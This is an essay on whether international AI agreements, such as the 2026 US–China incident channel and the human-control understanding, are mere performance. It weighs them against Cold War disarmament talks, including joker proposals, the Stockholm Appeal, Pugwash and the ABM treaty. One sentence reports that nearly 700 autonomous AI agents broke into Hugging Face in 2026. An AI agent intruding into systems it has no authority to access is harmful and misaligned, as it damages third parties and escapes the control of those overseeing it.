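# Are International AI Agreements Performative? Propaganda, Signalling and Cheap Talk in Arms-Control History

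## What the charge of performance means, and which agreements it concerns

International AI agreements are the declarations, treaties, dialogues and informal understandings in which governments set out how they intend to develop, use or restrain artificial intelligence. Governments have produced them steadily since 2023, and critics call many of them performative, meaning that they are made to be seen and have little substance. American and Soviet diplomats faced the same accusation between 1946 and 1963, when their governments traded proposals for nuclear disarmament that mostly came to nothing. Historians can now use part of the archives from those years to compare what the negotiators said in public with what they wrote to their own side, but nobody can yet make that comparison for AI agreements.

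In June 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a teletype link between Washington and Moscow, the "hotline", so that their leaders could reach each other in a crisis. In September 2026, at the end of Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents, meaning accidents or attacks that one country might have to explain quickly to the other. The news report *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) described the channel in its headline as "Nuclear-Hotline-Style".

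The AI channel and the 1963 hotline are alike in purpose, and neither takes a weapon or a computer away from anyone. But the 1963 memorandum had an annex that specified the circuits and the machines, and the link was working by the end of that August. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) gives the AI channel one sentence. On 11 November, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, was still describing the channel as something for the coming talks to create. A Manila Times report, *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026), called Xi's visit "marked more by pomp than substance". Whether that is also a fair verdict on the channel depends on which of several things the critic means by it.

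### Motive, content and effect

"Performative" can mean that the parties want applause more than they want the thing they propose, that the text obliges nobody to do anything, or that nothing changes afterwards. The first is a claim about motive and calls for evidence from private papers, the second is about content and can be checked in the text, and the third is about effect and takes years of conduct to judge. Critics often wrongly treat one of these claims as proof of the others.

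The motives behind an arms-control offer do not always predict its result. In November 1981 President Ronald Reagan offered to cancel the medium-range missiles that the United States planned to place in Europe if the Soviet Union scrapped the ones it already had. Some of the officials who had pushed for this offer expected Moscow to refuse and were content with that. Moscow did refuse, but in December 1987 the two governments signed a treaty on much the same terms, with inspections, and then destroyed the missiles.

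A government can propose disarmament for selfish reasons and still be sincere. American Heritage's *Disarmament Conferences*, an essay from about 1970, recounts how the Tsar of Russia invited the world to a disarmament conference in 1898. His government could not afford both new field guns and new warships, and it wanted every country to hold off on the guns so that it could spend the money on its navy. The invitation cited the burden of armaments but did not mention the budget problem. A proposal is usually considered sincere if its author would carry it out once the other side agreed to it, and the Tsar would have been delighted if the other powers had accepted his. They did not agree to it, but the conference, held at The Hague in 1899, set up a standing tribunal for disputes between states.

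Sincere offers also fail. At the Geneva disarmament conference of the early 1930s, President Herbert Hoover proposed that every nation cut its armaments by a third. The plan would have saved his government money, and there is little reason to doubt that he meant it. But the cut would have favoured Germany, which had almost nothing left to cut, and the weakly armed Soviet Union, and the plan was soon dropped.

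An agreement's content and its effect can differ just as easily. The peace settlement of 1919 explicitly barred Germany from having heavy artillery or military aircraft, but according to American Heritage, the German general staff tested such weapons in the Soviet Union by private arrangement until Hitler's time. Conversely, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all refrained from nuclear testing from late 1958 until September 1961 on the basis of separate announcements, without a treaty.

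The charge of performance against the AI incident channel is strong on content, because one sentence commits nobody to much. It is premature on effect and a guess on motive. The precedent is discouraging, however. The two governments opened an AI dialogue in Geneva in May 2024, and Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* reports that this channel did not survive the change of administration in Washington, though an arrangement can fail without anyone having planned it.

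### The vocabulary of the dispute

Arms control is any cooperation between potential enemies that makes war less likely, less destructive or less costly to prepare for. Disarmament is one form of it. A hotline is another, though it removes no weapons, and belongs to the class of confidence-building measures: modest steps, such as a hotline or advance notice of a missile test, that lower the risk of misreading and leave arsenals alone. Chris McGuire, a former official of the US National Security Council, thinks that AI talks with China could serve as such a measure. He also thinks, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, that the limited results of September may be close to the most that the relationship can bear. (VOA, the Voice of America, is a broadcaster funded by the US government.)

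Verification is how one party checks whether another is keeping an agreement. For nuclear weapons, it has relied on seismographs, satellites and inspectors. In November 2026, Bessent said on television that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions, but this agreement has no verification. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks contained the understanding, so there is not even an agreed text to check compliance against.

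Cheap talk is a statement that a speaker can make without giving anything up or committing to anything. It may be true, but a liar could make it just as easily, so the listener learns little from it. A costly signal is an act that a sincere state can tolerate but a bluffing state would find too damaging. For example, a state that intends to keep to a missile limit can put up with foreign inspectors counting its missiles, but the same inspections would be disastrous for a state that intends to cheat.

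A propaganda proposal is an offer that its author makes to win over an audience and expects or wants the other side to refuse. The other side may accept, however, and the author must then carry out the offer or be seen to back away from it. Vague declarations of goodwill do not carry this risk, so a propaganda proposal is less like cheap talk than it looks.

### Who is listening

A diplomatic statement has at least four audiences. The rival reads it for clues to what its author will do. Allies want to know whether their protector is about to negotiate without them. Neutral states, whose votes both superpowers courted at the United Nations in the 1950s, ask which superpower is being reasonable. The public at home wants peace, toughness or, quite often, both.

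A rival government may be only a small part of the audience for disarmament talk, as the Second Hague Conference of 1907 shows. Pacifists in Britain were pressing their government to take the lead in disarming, but King Edward VII privately told the German Kaiser that the disarmament talk was "humbug". The Kaiser agreed and passed the remark on to President Theodore Roosevelt, who had instructed the American delegation to show no interest in disarmament unless another nation raised it. All three governments attended, but the talk of disarmament was hardly meant to persuade these leaders.

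Each government now publishes its own summary, or readout, of a meeting and can write it for the audience it cares about. Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reported that in September 2026 the White House announced a "US-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using the term Trump prefers to "AI", and said the two leaders had agreed on that term. The Chinese text uses "AI" throughout. The texts also differ on whether the next exchange is due "by" or "in" November, but otherwise they commit the two governments to the same thing in nearly the same words. The readouts differed more after the presidents' meeting in Beijing that May. Fox News observed that the White House left Taiwan out of its readout, while China's foreign ministry quoted Xi as calling it the most important issue between the two countries.

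Both governments also address audiences other than each other. Xi announced China's Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023 at a forum attended largely by leaders of developing countries, shortly before Britain held its own AI summit. Trump declared the United States opposed to any "globalist regulation" of AI, which suits his supporters at home, and then told the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen that "we have to watch it". This does not show that either government is insincere, because governments also appeal to other audiences about agreements they intend to keep.

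### The agreements in order

The nuclear talks ran as follows.

- June 1946: Bernard Baruch presents the American plan for international control of atomic energy at the United Nations; the Soviet Union answers with its own plan within days.
- May 1955: the Soviet Union proposes disarmament in stages, and moves towards several Western positions.
- July 1955: President Eisenhower proposes "Open Skies", under which each side could photograph the other from the air.
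- Late 1958: the three nuclear powers open test-ban talks in Geneva and stop testing.
- September 1961: American and Soviet negotiators publish joint principles for general disarmament, weeks after Moscow has resumed testing.
- June 1963: Washington and Moscow agree on the hotline.
- August 1963: the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union sign a treaty banning all nuclear tests except those underground.
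- July 1968: the Non-Proliferation Treaty, meant to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, opens for signature.
- May 1972: the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) yield a treaty on missile defences and an interim limit on long-range missiles.
- June 1979: the two leaders sign SALT II, on which the US Senate never votes.
- November 1981: Reagan makes his offer on medium-range missiles.
- December 1987: Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev sign the treaty that abolishes them.

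The AI list is shorter in years and more crowded. Most of its entries are declarations or meetings.

- October 2023: China publishes its Global AI Governance Initiative, as MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) records (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, in California).
- November 2023: governments including the American and the Chinese endorse the Bletchley Declaration on the risks of advanced AI, at the British summit.
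- May 2024: American and Chinese officials meet in Geneva; a second international summit follows in Seoul.
- September 2024: the Council of Europe opens a binding convention on AI for signature, and a separate conference in Seoul on military AI issues a non-binding "blueprint".
- November 2024: Presidents Biden and Xi affirm in Lima that humans must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons.
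- February 2025: the United States and Britain decline to sign the declaration of the Paris summit.
- July 2025: China publishes an action plan and proposes a global AI cooperation organisation.
- February 2026: the summit series moves to New Delhi.
- May 2026: Beijing confirms a formal dialogue with Washington, according to South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026).
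- September 2026: the first session takes place inside the two countries' trade talks, as the Chinese state-run daily reported in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026); the incident channel follows days later.
- 19 November 2026: Trump and Xi meet in Shenzhen, where Xi calls for AI to remain under human control.
- 27 November 2026: the date that both governments set for the next AI dialogue, according to the Taiwanese news site udn in udn's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*.

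### Where the nuclear comparison gives out

In *International Control of Powerful Technology*, Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) studied the atomic proposals of the 1940s for lessons about AI, and they note where the analogy fails. States controlled and funded nuclear technology in its first decades, whereas private companies build most AI and will probably continue to do so whatever governments do. A leader using the 1963 hotline could talk about weapons his own government held, but a government that wants to warn its rival about a runaway AI system must first learn of the accident, very likely from a company. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both countries would need domestic rules requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents, and then a shared threshold for notifying each other.

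Civilian use is another difficulty. In the 1940s nobody knew what atomic energy was worth economically, and few places had any. AI is already used across the economy, so limiting it might harm hospitals or banks in a way that limiting warheads does not. Newcomers can also enter the field more easily than they could enter atomic energy.

AI is also harder to monitor than nuclear weapons. A country can detect another's nuclear tests and missile deployments from outside, without permission. Nuclear materials also pass through a supply chain that governments can police without disrupting much industry. But from outside, a data centre training a dangerous model looks much like one doing something else. Submitting to inspection is one of the best costly signals a state can send that its promises are sincere. Where inspection is hard to arrange, promises stay closer to cheap talk, even when the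 state making them is honest.

Once a nuclear power can absorb a surprise attack and still strike back, further warheads add little, and it can give some up without losing much. Zaidi and Dafoe saw "no obvious plateau" of this kind for AI. In McGuire's account of the present rivalry, the United States is ahead and China is close enough to believe that it can catch up, so neither has an obvious reason to stop where it is.

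Some of their other contrasts are weaker now. In 2021 they judged the great powers to be much less locked in a zero-sum contest than Washington and Moscow had been in 1946, which is harder to defend today. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips three days before the Shenzhen meeting, over Beijing's protests. They also warned that a new technology might do no visible harm before governments tried to control it. AI has since done visible harm. In 2026, nearly 700 autonomous agents built on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The episode was alarming, but far less destructive than the bombing of Hiroshima, which the negotiators of 1946 had in mind.

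Most of these differences concern who owns the technology to be limited, what other uses it has, and whether anyone can count it. They make the nuclear treaties a poor template for an AI treaty. They weaken the comparison of offers and motives much less, since a government that hears a rival propose restraint in front of four audiences faces the same problem of interpreting the offer, whatever the technology. But the evidence for that comparison is uneven. Zaidi and Dafoe concentrate on the United States because historians have done comparatively little work on the Soviet side, so American double-dealing may look more common than Soviet double-dealing partly because more of it has been discovered.

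## The case that disarmament talks are mostly performance

The American and Soviet governments spent much of the period from 1946 to 1960 talking about disarmament while running the largest arms race in history. In *The diplomacy of disarmament*, the political scientist Joseph Nogee (1960) thought the failure of the talks was easy to explain. The United States would not disarm without inspection, the Soviet Union would not admit inspectors on terms that Washington accepted, and a government that lowers its defences in front of an enemy puts itself at risk. Nogee was puzzled that the two sides kept negotiating, and he concluded that they had found uses for talks that failed. In 1962 he and John Spanier devoted a book to the argument, *The Politics of Disarmament: A Study in Soviet-American Gamesmanship*.

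Neither superpower could walk away from the talks without political damage. People around the world were horrified by the atomic bomb after Hiroshima, and again when both superpowers tested hydrogen devices in 1952 and 1953. In 1954 a group of Marshall Islanders petitioned the United Nations about the American tests in their islands. General Assembly votes had no legal force, but losing one hurt a superpower that was courting the neutral states. A government in that position wants the talks to continue and the other side to be blamed when they fail.

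### How a joker works

According to Nogee, every plan from either side consisted mostly of attractive proposals that were easy to describe, such as a ban on atomic weapons or a deep cut in armies. Each plan also contained at least one demand that the other side could not meet, which Nogee called the joker. Because the plan came as a package, the other side had to reject all of it, and the side that proposed it could then claim that its rival opposed disarmament itself. To explain the refusal, the rival had to discuss troop ratios or voting rules, which few newspaper readers would follow.

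A government could repeat the move, as the Soviet Union did in the argument over the size of armies. In 1948 its delegate Andrei Vyshinsky called on the great powers to cut their forces by a third. Equal percentage cuts sounded fair but would have left the West permanently outnumbered, because the Soviet army was so much larger. The Western governments refused and asked for fixed ceilings. In 1952 they proposed 1 to 1.5 million men each for the United States, the Soviet Union and China. In May 1955 Moscow accepted almost exactly those figures, on condition that every country close its military bases on foreign soil, which Nogee took to mean the end of NATO.

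When Soviet delegates pressed the same figures in 1956, the United States rejected them, although it had once proposed them itself, and asked for 2.5 million. Harold Stassen, the American negotiator, explained that the West had offered the lower ceiling under conditions that Moscow still refused. Moscow then accepted 2.5 million, first as part of a package with an unconditional ban on using nuclear weapons, and in April 1957 with a demand for a second cut to 1.5 million. Washington offered later cuts to 2.1 and then 1.7 million, but only if the two sides were making progress towards settling their political disputes. The Soviet Union turned that down, and after nine years the two sides were no nearer to an agreement, although their numbers had moved close together.

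The United States also treated disarmament talks as a performance. For years it had blamed the lack of a nuclear test ban on the Soviet refusal of international control. In June 1957 Moscow reversed itself and agreed to control posts on Soviet territory. The United States accepted the idea "in principle" and then demanded that both countries also stop making fissile material for bombs, under inspection. President Eisenhower had suggested such a cutoff before, but never as a condition for ending tests. Nogee called the condition a "joker", a term the other side was bound to reject, and said the same of the demand to suspend the veto in the American atomic plan of 1946. Declassified papers in the National Security Archive's *We can't go on the way we are* support him on the cutoff. They suggest that the proposal was integral to Cold War propaganda and diplomatic campaigns, which helps explain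 why it got nowhere in the 1960s.

A government that proposes disarmament gains credit with neutral countries and its own voters while keeping every weapon. Davis (1986), in *Nuclear Arms Control*, called this "arms control as theater" and was unusually frank about the West's part in it for a serving US Navy captain writing at a State Department institute. Davis argued that Western voters wanted nuclear weapons gone but expected the Soviets to cheat. Talks without an agreement suited these voters well, because they could believe their governments were pursuing disarmament without having to decide whether to trust Moscow. The Soviet government used the talks to divide Western governments from each other and from their voters.

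American officials assessed the propaganda effects of disarmament proposals. The CIA's *Memorandum for General Smith from FNJ*, from the early 1950s, summarises a staff study of a proposal that the United States had made with two allies. The study found that the proceedings had reassured Europeans of American sincerity and begun to break the Soviet "near-monopoly" on peace propaganda. It added that Moscow seemed to regard the proposal as psychological warfare. This supports the case that the talks were performance, though a sincere government would also have assessed their propaganda effects.

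Nogee was more careful than many who have borrowed his argument. He rejected the idea that leaders were playing "a coldly cynical game", and he granted that some jokers may have been bargaining points or the residue of quarrels inside a government, though he thought they prevented agreement all the same. But his theory is very hard to refute, because it counts an unacceptable clause as a joker even if its author later drops it. Nogee's explanation in that case is that the joker had outlived its usefulness. The United States formally dropped the cutoff condition early in 1959, but a negotiator who had wanted a test ban all along and had begun by asking for too much would have done the same.

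### Bans for the weaker side, freezes for the leader

A second sceptical argument is that each side's proposals reflected its place in the military balance. Moscow usually lagged behind in weapons technology, as Walter Clemens explains in the encyclopedia entry *Arms Control*, so its diplomats called for banning new weapons or abolishing those it did not yet have. If every country's weapons were reduced to the same level, Russia's size would let it field the largest army. American diplomats called for freezing the existing balance because Washington was usually ahead.

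The United States and the Soviet Union also disagreed about inspection. The United States had few secrets to protect and wanted inspectors in place before disarmament began. The Soviet Union, which used secrecy to hide its weaknesses as well as its strengths, wanted to disarm first and admit inspectors later, if at all. Because the Russian word *kontrol* means checking or counting, Soviet diplomats complained that "arms control" was a Western plan to count weapons without getting rid of any.

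Each side could see what the other stood to gain, and each refused. There is a more ordinary explanation for this than the sceptics' view that the offers were for show.

A government that proposes to abolish a weapon it lacks would be delighted if the other side accepted, and so would a leading power that asks its rival to stay behind. Both offers are selfish, like the Tsar's in 1898, but sincere. The joker theory requires a proposer who wants a refusal, whereas the pattern Clemens describes requires only a proposer who asks for too much.

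The text of an offer seldom shows whether the proposer is sincere. In *Soviet Interests in Arms Control and Disarmament*, a 1965 study for the US government's arms control agency, Bloomfield, Clemens and Griffiths compared inferring Soviet intentions from diplomats' speeches to inferring an elephant's shape from its trunk. They looked instead at the military balance, the Soviet economy, the quarrel with China and divisions among the leaders, but declined to say how much each factor mattered.

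### The Stockholm Appeal

The sceptics' best case is a petition issued in March 1950 by the World Committee of Partisans of Peace, an organisation that the Soviet leadership backed and steered. The committee, meeting in Stockholm under the French physicist and Communist Frédéric Joliot-Curie, demanded a ban on atomic weapons and strict international control to enforce it. The petition, a few sentences long, also declared that the first government to use such weapons would be committing a crime against humanity, and asked people of good will everywhere to sign.

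The organisers claimed about 273 million signatures by the end of the year, or roughly one for every nine people alive, and later claimed more. The Soviet share, about 115 million, was the country's entire adult population, which suggests that Soviet citizens had little freedom to refuse. But millions also signed in France and Italy, where they could have refused, and there is no reason to doubt that most of them feared the bomb.

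The Appeal fits Clemens's pattern closely. The United States had about 300 atomic bombs in 1950, while the Soviet Union had first tested one in August 1949. NATO's members counted on American bombs to offset the Soviet army, and the Appeal condemned whoever used the bomb first but did not mention armies. It called for control but did not say who would inspect what. Nogee thought that Soviet demands of this type were too extreme for even Moscow to take seriously, and that their purpose was to associate the Soviet Union with abolishing the bomb without giving anything up.

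In June 1950, while canvassers were still collecting signatures for the Stockholm Appeal, North Korea invaded the South with Soviet weapons. The US Secretary of State, Dean Acheson, called the Appeal a propaganda trick. His government then overreacted by prosecuting the scholar W. E. B. Du Bois, whose organisation had circulated the petition in America, for failing to register as a foreign agent. A judge dismissed the case in November 1951.

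The charge of performance holds for the Appeal because no government had put it forward as an offer, so no rival could accept it and oblige Moscow to deliver. Khrushchev took a larger risk nine years later.

### General and complete disarmament

On 18 September 1959 the Soviet premier, Nikita Khrushchev, told the UN General Assembly that all states should disarm completely within four years. His plan would abolish armies, navies, air forces and nuclear weapons, along with general staffs, war ministries and military schools. Governments would first reduce their troops and conventional arms, then disband their remaining forces and close their bases, and destroy their nuclear weapons and missiles only in the third and last stage. Khrushchev's speech overshadowed a comprehensive three-stage plan that the British Foreign Secretary, Selwyn Lloyd, had presented the day before.

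If the plan had a joker, it was inspection. Khrushchev promised strict control, but only after the parties had reached an agreement. In the written version, his government said that anyone who demanded control before disarmament was in effect blocking a solution. Nogee, a critic of the plan, admitted that the fear behind this was justified, since inspectors would learn far more in a closed country than in an open one. The Soviet position on inspection could therefore protect a real interest and still be useful as propaganda.

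Other parts of the episode fit the sceptics' account less well. Khrushchev offered a fallback in case the West would not accept total disarmament: a test ban, an inspected zone in Europe with fewer foreign troops, a nuclear-free zone, a non-aggression pact, the removal of foreign bases and an agreement against surprise attack. He also said that the Soviet proposals of May 1955 were still a good basis for a deal. Most of the fallback measures would not have disarmed anyone, but Khrushchev would have had little reason to offer them if he wanted only a refusal. In January 1960 he announced that the Soviet Union would cut its own forces by 1.2 million men without waiting for the West. He suspended the cuts in July 1961, during the Berlin crisis.

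Ten nations met in Geneva in March 1960 to negotiate disarmament. By June the Soviet delegation was presenting a plan as new, but Time's *DISARMAMENT* (1960) dismissed it as another reshuffle of the old one. The plan now included the French idea of abolishing every vehicle that could deliver a nuclear weapon, which made it harder for the West to refuse gracefully. The Soviet delegates and their allies walked out that month.

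On 20 September 1961 the American negotiator John McCloy and his Soviet counterpart Valerian Zorin issued a joint statement of principles for general and complete disarmament. Disarmament would proceed in stages, each with a time limit, and would be balanced so that no state gained an advantage at any point. States would keep only the forces they needed for internal order and for a UN peace force. An international organisation would verify each step, and its inspectors would have unrestricted access, without veto, wherever they needed it.

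McCloy and Zorin could not agree on one point, which they dealt with in letters. McCloy wanted inspectors to verify the forces a country kept as well as those it destroyed. Zorin refused, regarding this as control over armaments, or licensed espionage. Under his version, inspectors could watch the Soviet Union scrap a thousand missiles but could not check how many it still had. Forty days after the statement, the Soviet Union exploded the largest bomb in history. Both governments put forward draft treaties in 1962, but neither came close to adoption.

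A sceptic can fairly say that both governments got credit for favouring total disarmament and gave up nothing for it. This doesn't show that neither would have accepted a deal, because a sincere offer earns the same praise as a fraudulent one. The useful evidence is how a government responds when the other side accepts its offer or when the terms improve. Some of that evidence supports the sceptics, notably the American retreat from its own troop ceilings in 1956. But in December 1959 the Soviet Union signed the Antarctic Treaty, which gives each party's inspectors complete freedom of access at any time. Antarctica had little military value, as Nogee pointed out, so the Soviet Union gave up little by signing. Its agreement still suggests that Moscow objected more to what inspectors would see in Russia than to inspection itself.

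Reagan's offer on medium-range missiles is a harder test of this case. In 1983 Time saw "no way" that Moscow would accept it, and in June 1986 Davis wrote that the Geneva talks were deadlocked and that each side was performing for an audience. Yet the treaty of December 1987 obliged the Soviet Union to destroy more missiles than the United States. By then the American missiles were in place and Moscow had a new leader. The sceptics described the talks accurately, but they mistook a refusal under one set of conditions for a permanent one. Davis did not make this mistake. He thought that a breakthrough was possible and that agreements were worth pursuing even if the talks were theatre.

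### Empty promises and one-sided ones

Sceptics of AI agreements fall into two camps that people often confuse. The first thinks the agreements are empty. Karman Lucero (2024), in Project Syndicate's *Managing the Sino-American AI Race*, wrote after the first official US–China session on AI that both countries would go on paying "lip service to dialogue", and that each wanted the rest of the world to see it talking. He doubted that any single treaty could cover such a broad subject and put more hope in Track II talks, which are held between unofficial experts. A CNN analysis of September 2026, relayed by the Greek news site Newsbomb, predicted that Xi's visit to Washington would be more spectacle than substance, and contrasted it with the Reagan–Gorbachev summits, which had prepared real cuts in weapons.

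The international AI summits have drawn the same complaint, sometimes from people who attended them. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, called the Paris summit of February 2025 a "missed opportunity". The British government refused to sign the summit's declaration, partly because, it said, the text lacked practical clarity on global governance. These criticisms concern the summits' content and are not evidence that the hosts were insincere.

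The other camp fears that an agreement would restrain only one side. *AI Dialogue with China: Talk, But Don't Sign Anything*, published in May 2026 by the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, argues that formal limits hold back the party that honours them and help the one that does not. It cites the naval treaty of 1922, which capped battleships. When Japan left the system in 1934, its former partners had spent years planning their fleets around limits that Japan no longer observed. It also cites the Soviet Union, which stayed in the biological weapons treaty and broke it in secret. According to the institute, AI invites both kinds of defection. It has no equivalent of a ship's tonnage, because the number of parameters in a model (the values adjusted during training) does not reliably track what the model can do, and a research programme that complied with a treaty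 would look the same as one that did not.

The two camps cannot both be right about the same text, because an agreement that binds nobody cannot put the honest side at a disadvantage. R Street's answer is that officials who need something to show for a summit start with talk and end up with binding commitments. The institute worried in particular that the US Treasury, which led the American side, would negotiate technical rules it did not understand.

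The point about verification is strong, and nobody has a good answer to it yet. The naval example is weaker. Japan gave formal notice two years before its obligations ended, which gave its rivals a warning they would not have had without a treaty. Congress, as well as the treaties, also held back the US Navy. It had left the navy below the permitted strength in cruisers, destroyers and submarines, and voted only in 1934 to build up to the limits.

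R Street does favour talks, voluntary norms and a crisis hotline. Some former American officials go further. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports their view that AI talks give Washington valuable insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. But if Washington cannot tell whether China is keeping a treaty, it cannot tell whether China is keeping a voluntary norm either. In the 1980s The New York Review of Books made a similar objection to Paul Nitze, a veteran American negotiator, who had explained at length how hard it was to reach agreements with Moscow and then proposed "constructive discussions" that would lead each side to act in step with the other. A voluntary norm is easier to abandon than a treaty, which is an advantage, but it also gives China less reason to rely on the norm.

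Chinese critics make the old complaint about freezes. According to Lucero, many Chinese experts on AI governance regard the American negotiating strategy as disingenuous, or as a gambit to lock China into second place. The dangers that American officials want to discuss seem distant to them, while American restrictions on chip exports are hurting Chinese companies now. Clearly referring to the United States without naming it, Premier Li Qiang warned in Shanghai in July 2025 that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies.

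Spanier and Nogee's mechanism fits today's AI diplomacy rather badly, because it depends on refusals. The declarations since 2023 have mostly been mild enough for nearly everyone to sign, so the better charge against them is cheap talk. A joker, a demand made because the other side will reject it, would most likely involve export controls. In the 2024 talks China resisted American attempts to discuss AI risks separately from the controls. If Beijing made removing them a condition of a safety agreement, Washington would almost certainly refuse, and Beijing could blame it for the failure. But the controls are also a genuine grievance, so a sincere Chinese government would raise them too. Washington could test Beijing's sincerity by offering some relief from the controls and seeing whether it then signed.

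## The case that such talks do real work between rivals

The sceptics' argument is strongest when two governments share no interests. In 1961 the economist Thomas Schelling and the political scientist Morton Halperin argued that nuclear powers always share some. Their book *Strategy and Arms Control* started from the premise that the United States and the Soviet Union both wanted to avoid a war that neither had chosen. That gave them something to negotiate about even while they remained hostile.

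People who accept this premise have given the sceptics two answers that are hard to reconcile. Some think officials learn from the talks and come away with a different idea of what makes their country safe. Others think the agreements are real but that governments sign them to gain an advantage over their rivals.

### A war that both sides start

*Negotiating Primacy*, by the historian James Cameron (2025), summarises the 1961 book's reasoning. Long-range missiles arrive quickly, and the side that fires first can destroy many of its enemy's missiles before they leave the ground. Each government therefore keeps its forces ready to fire first or, failing that, to be "a close second". In a crisis, either might attack simply because it expects the other to.

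Missile defences make this worse. Suppose that each side has 1,000 missiles and that a surprise attack would destroy 900 of the other side's. The victim could still fire back with 100, which is enough to ruin the attacker, so neither side attacks. If each side then gets interceptors that can stop 100 missiles, they would be nearly useless against a first strike by 1,000 missiles but would stop the entire retaliation. Both governments would then have reason to strike first and to fear that the other will. The obvious remedy for each is to build more missiles, so the defences also speed up the arms race.

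Schelling and Halperin called a balance stable if both sides had stronger reasons not to start a war than to start one. They wanted governments to favour weapons suited to retaliation but poorly suited to surprise attack, and to consider limits on very accurate missiles and on defences. A government could accept all this out of self-interest, without trusting its rival's intentions. In March 1969 Schelling told a congressional committee that the prospects for talks with Moscow were "serious and businesslike", and contrasted them with the "fantasy and pretense" about general and complete disarmament at the start of the decade. He thus shared the sceptics' view of Khrushchev's plan and its American counterpart, but thought that serious talks could follow them.

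### How the idea reached Moscow

No two nuclear powers had fought a nuclear war, so governments could not learn from experience how one might start. Emanuel Adler (1992), in *The emergence of cooperation*, argues that leaders had to rely on theories instead, and that a loose network of American experts supplied them. He calls such a network an "epistemic community", meaning people from different professions who share beliefs about cause and effect, are recognised as experts, and want the same policy. In his account, the experts developed the theory of stability in the United States, the American government adopted it as the basis for negotiations, and it then spread to the Soviet Union. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, which limited defences against missiles, put the theory into law.

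The theory was not obvious, even in Washington. One of the experts, the engineer Jerome Wiesner, had helped run a government study of civil and military defence in 1957. It convinced him that no defence could prevent an enormous loss of life as long as Moscow was prepared to match American spending. But most senior officers found the new theories odd, because they seemed to imply that the United States should leave its cities undefended.

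American scientists took the argument to their Soviet colleagues through the Pugwash conferences, which had brought together scientists from both blocs since 1957. At the conference in Udaipur, India, in early 1964, Jack Ruina and Murray Gell-Mann presented a paper on missile defence and the arms race. Frank von Hippel writes in *Arms control physics* (1989) that American scientists told Soviet ones that year that defences would not work against a determined enemy and would provoke a race between offence and defence. The Americans proposed a treaty to limit such defences. In *Unarmed Forces* (1999), the fullest study of these contacts, the political scientist Matthew Evangelista found signs that the head of the Soviet delegation was sceptical in January 1964 but had come to agree by the end of the year, after further private meetings.

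A smaller group of Americans and Soviets under the Harvard biochemist Paul Doty continued the discussion until 1975. Bernd Kubbig's *Communicators in the Cold War* credits Pugwash and the Doty group with a major part in getting the Soviet Union to adopt an approach to arms control that had been alien to it and to accept the American scientists' case on missile defence.

Soviet scientists needed the Communist Party's permission to travel to Pugwash meetings. Evangelista (1995), in *The paradox of state strength*, cites party archive files showing that in January 1960 the president of the Academy of Sciences proposed that the Central Committee send a delegation to a Pugwash meeting on nuclear testing. The party's Secretariat dealt with the proposal the next month. The Soviet government hoped to use Pugwash for propaganda, and a sceptic will take the party's control over attendance as proof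 that it was a propaganda outlet. But that control also meant the scientists had people in the party to report to.

Evangelista thinks a highly centralised state makes it harder for disarmament campaigners to reach leaders, but easier for a leader they persuade to change policy. Campaigners had considerable success with Soviet policy in the 1980s, even though the closed system gave them few ways in. After 1989 they could speak freely but achieved less, because a leader they persuaded then had to win over many others.

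### What else could explain the change

The evidence linking Pugwash to the treaty is circumstantial. Soviet scientists heard the argument in 1964, some of them had access to the leadership, and Soviet negotiators later used the same argument. Soviet officials also attended a meeting of the Doty group in December 1967. But historians have found very little record of any scientist putting the case directly to Leonid Brezhnev or his colleagues. Rubinson (2019), in *Pugwash literature review*, lists the privacy of the conferences and the organisation's complicated structure among the obstacles to research. Evangelista later wrote for ISSF, an academic forum on international security, that newer work by Russian and other historians gives a much richer account of the Soviet side than his own.

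The timing also casts doubt on whether the scientists had persuaded the Soviet leadership by 1967. In November 1964, months after Udaipur, the Soviet army paraded what looked like a new missile interceptor through Moscow. In June 1967, at Glassboro, New Jersey, President Lyndon Johnson and his Defence Secretary, Robert McNamara, put the case against missile defences to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, the second most powerful member of the leadership. By McNamara's account, Kosygin replied angrily that defence was moral and offence was not.

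Moscow also had several reasons to sign that had nothing to do with theory, some of which Adler himself lists. Soviet leaders thought the Americans were well ahead in technology, wanted formal recognition as equals, and hoped for better relations with the West and for savings to spend on the civilian economy. Their own interceptors had performed poorly, so they gave up little by limiting them. The Soviets may also have learned the value of arms control partly from the Cuban missile crisis. In the early 1960s, analysts at RAND, a research institute working for the US Air Force, saw no interest in technical arms control among Soviet military planners. Another observer, James Dougherty, dated the first signs of change to after the crisis.

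The scientists probably supplied the argument, but it is unlikely to have decided the matter. They may instead have made an American proposal believable. In 1964 a Soviet leader could easily have taken a request to stop defending Soviet cities for a trick. The same proposal would have seemed less suspicious coming from his own physicists, who had spent years trying to find the flaw in it.

Officials can also learn what the other side fears. *Working with the Adversary* (2023), a study by the American research organisation CNA, examines how policymakers in the early Cold War learned to cooperate by experiment. One of its cases is the 1964–1966 bargain over nuclear weapons in NATO. The United States had proposed a fleet of missile ships with crews from several allied countries, partly to give West Germany a role in the alliance's nuclear plans. Moscow's great fear was that West Germany would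 get its own nuclear weapons.

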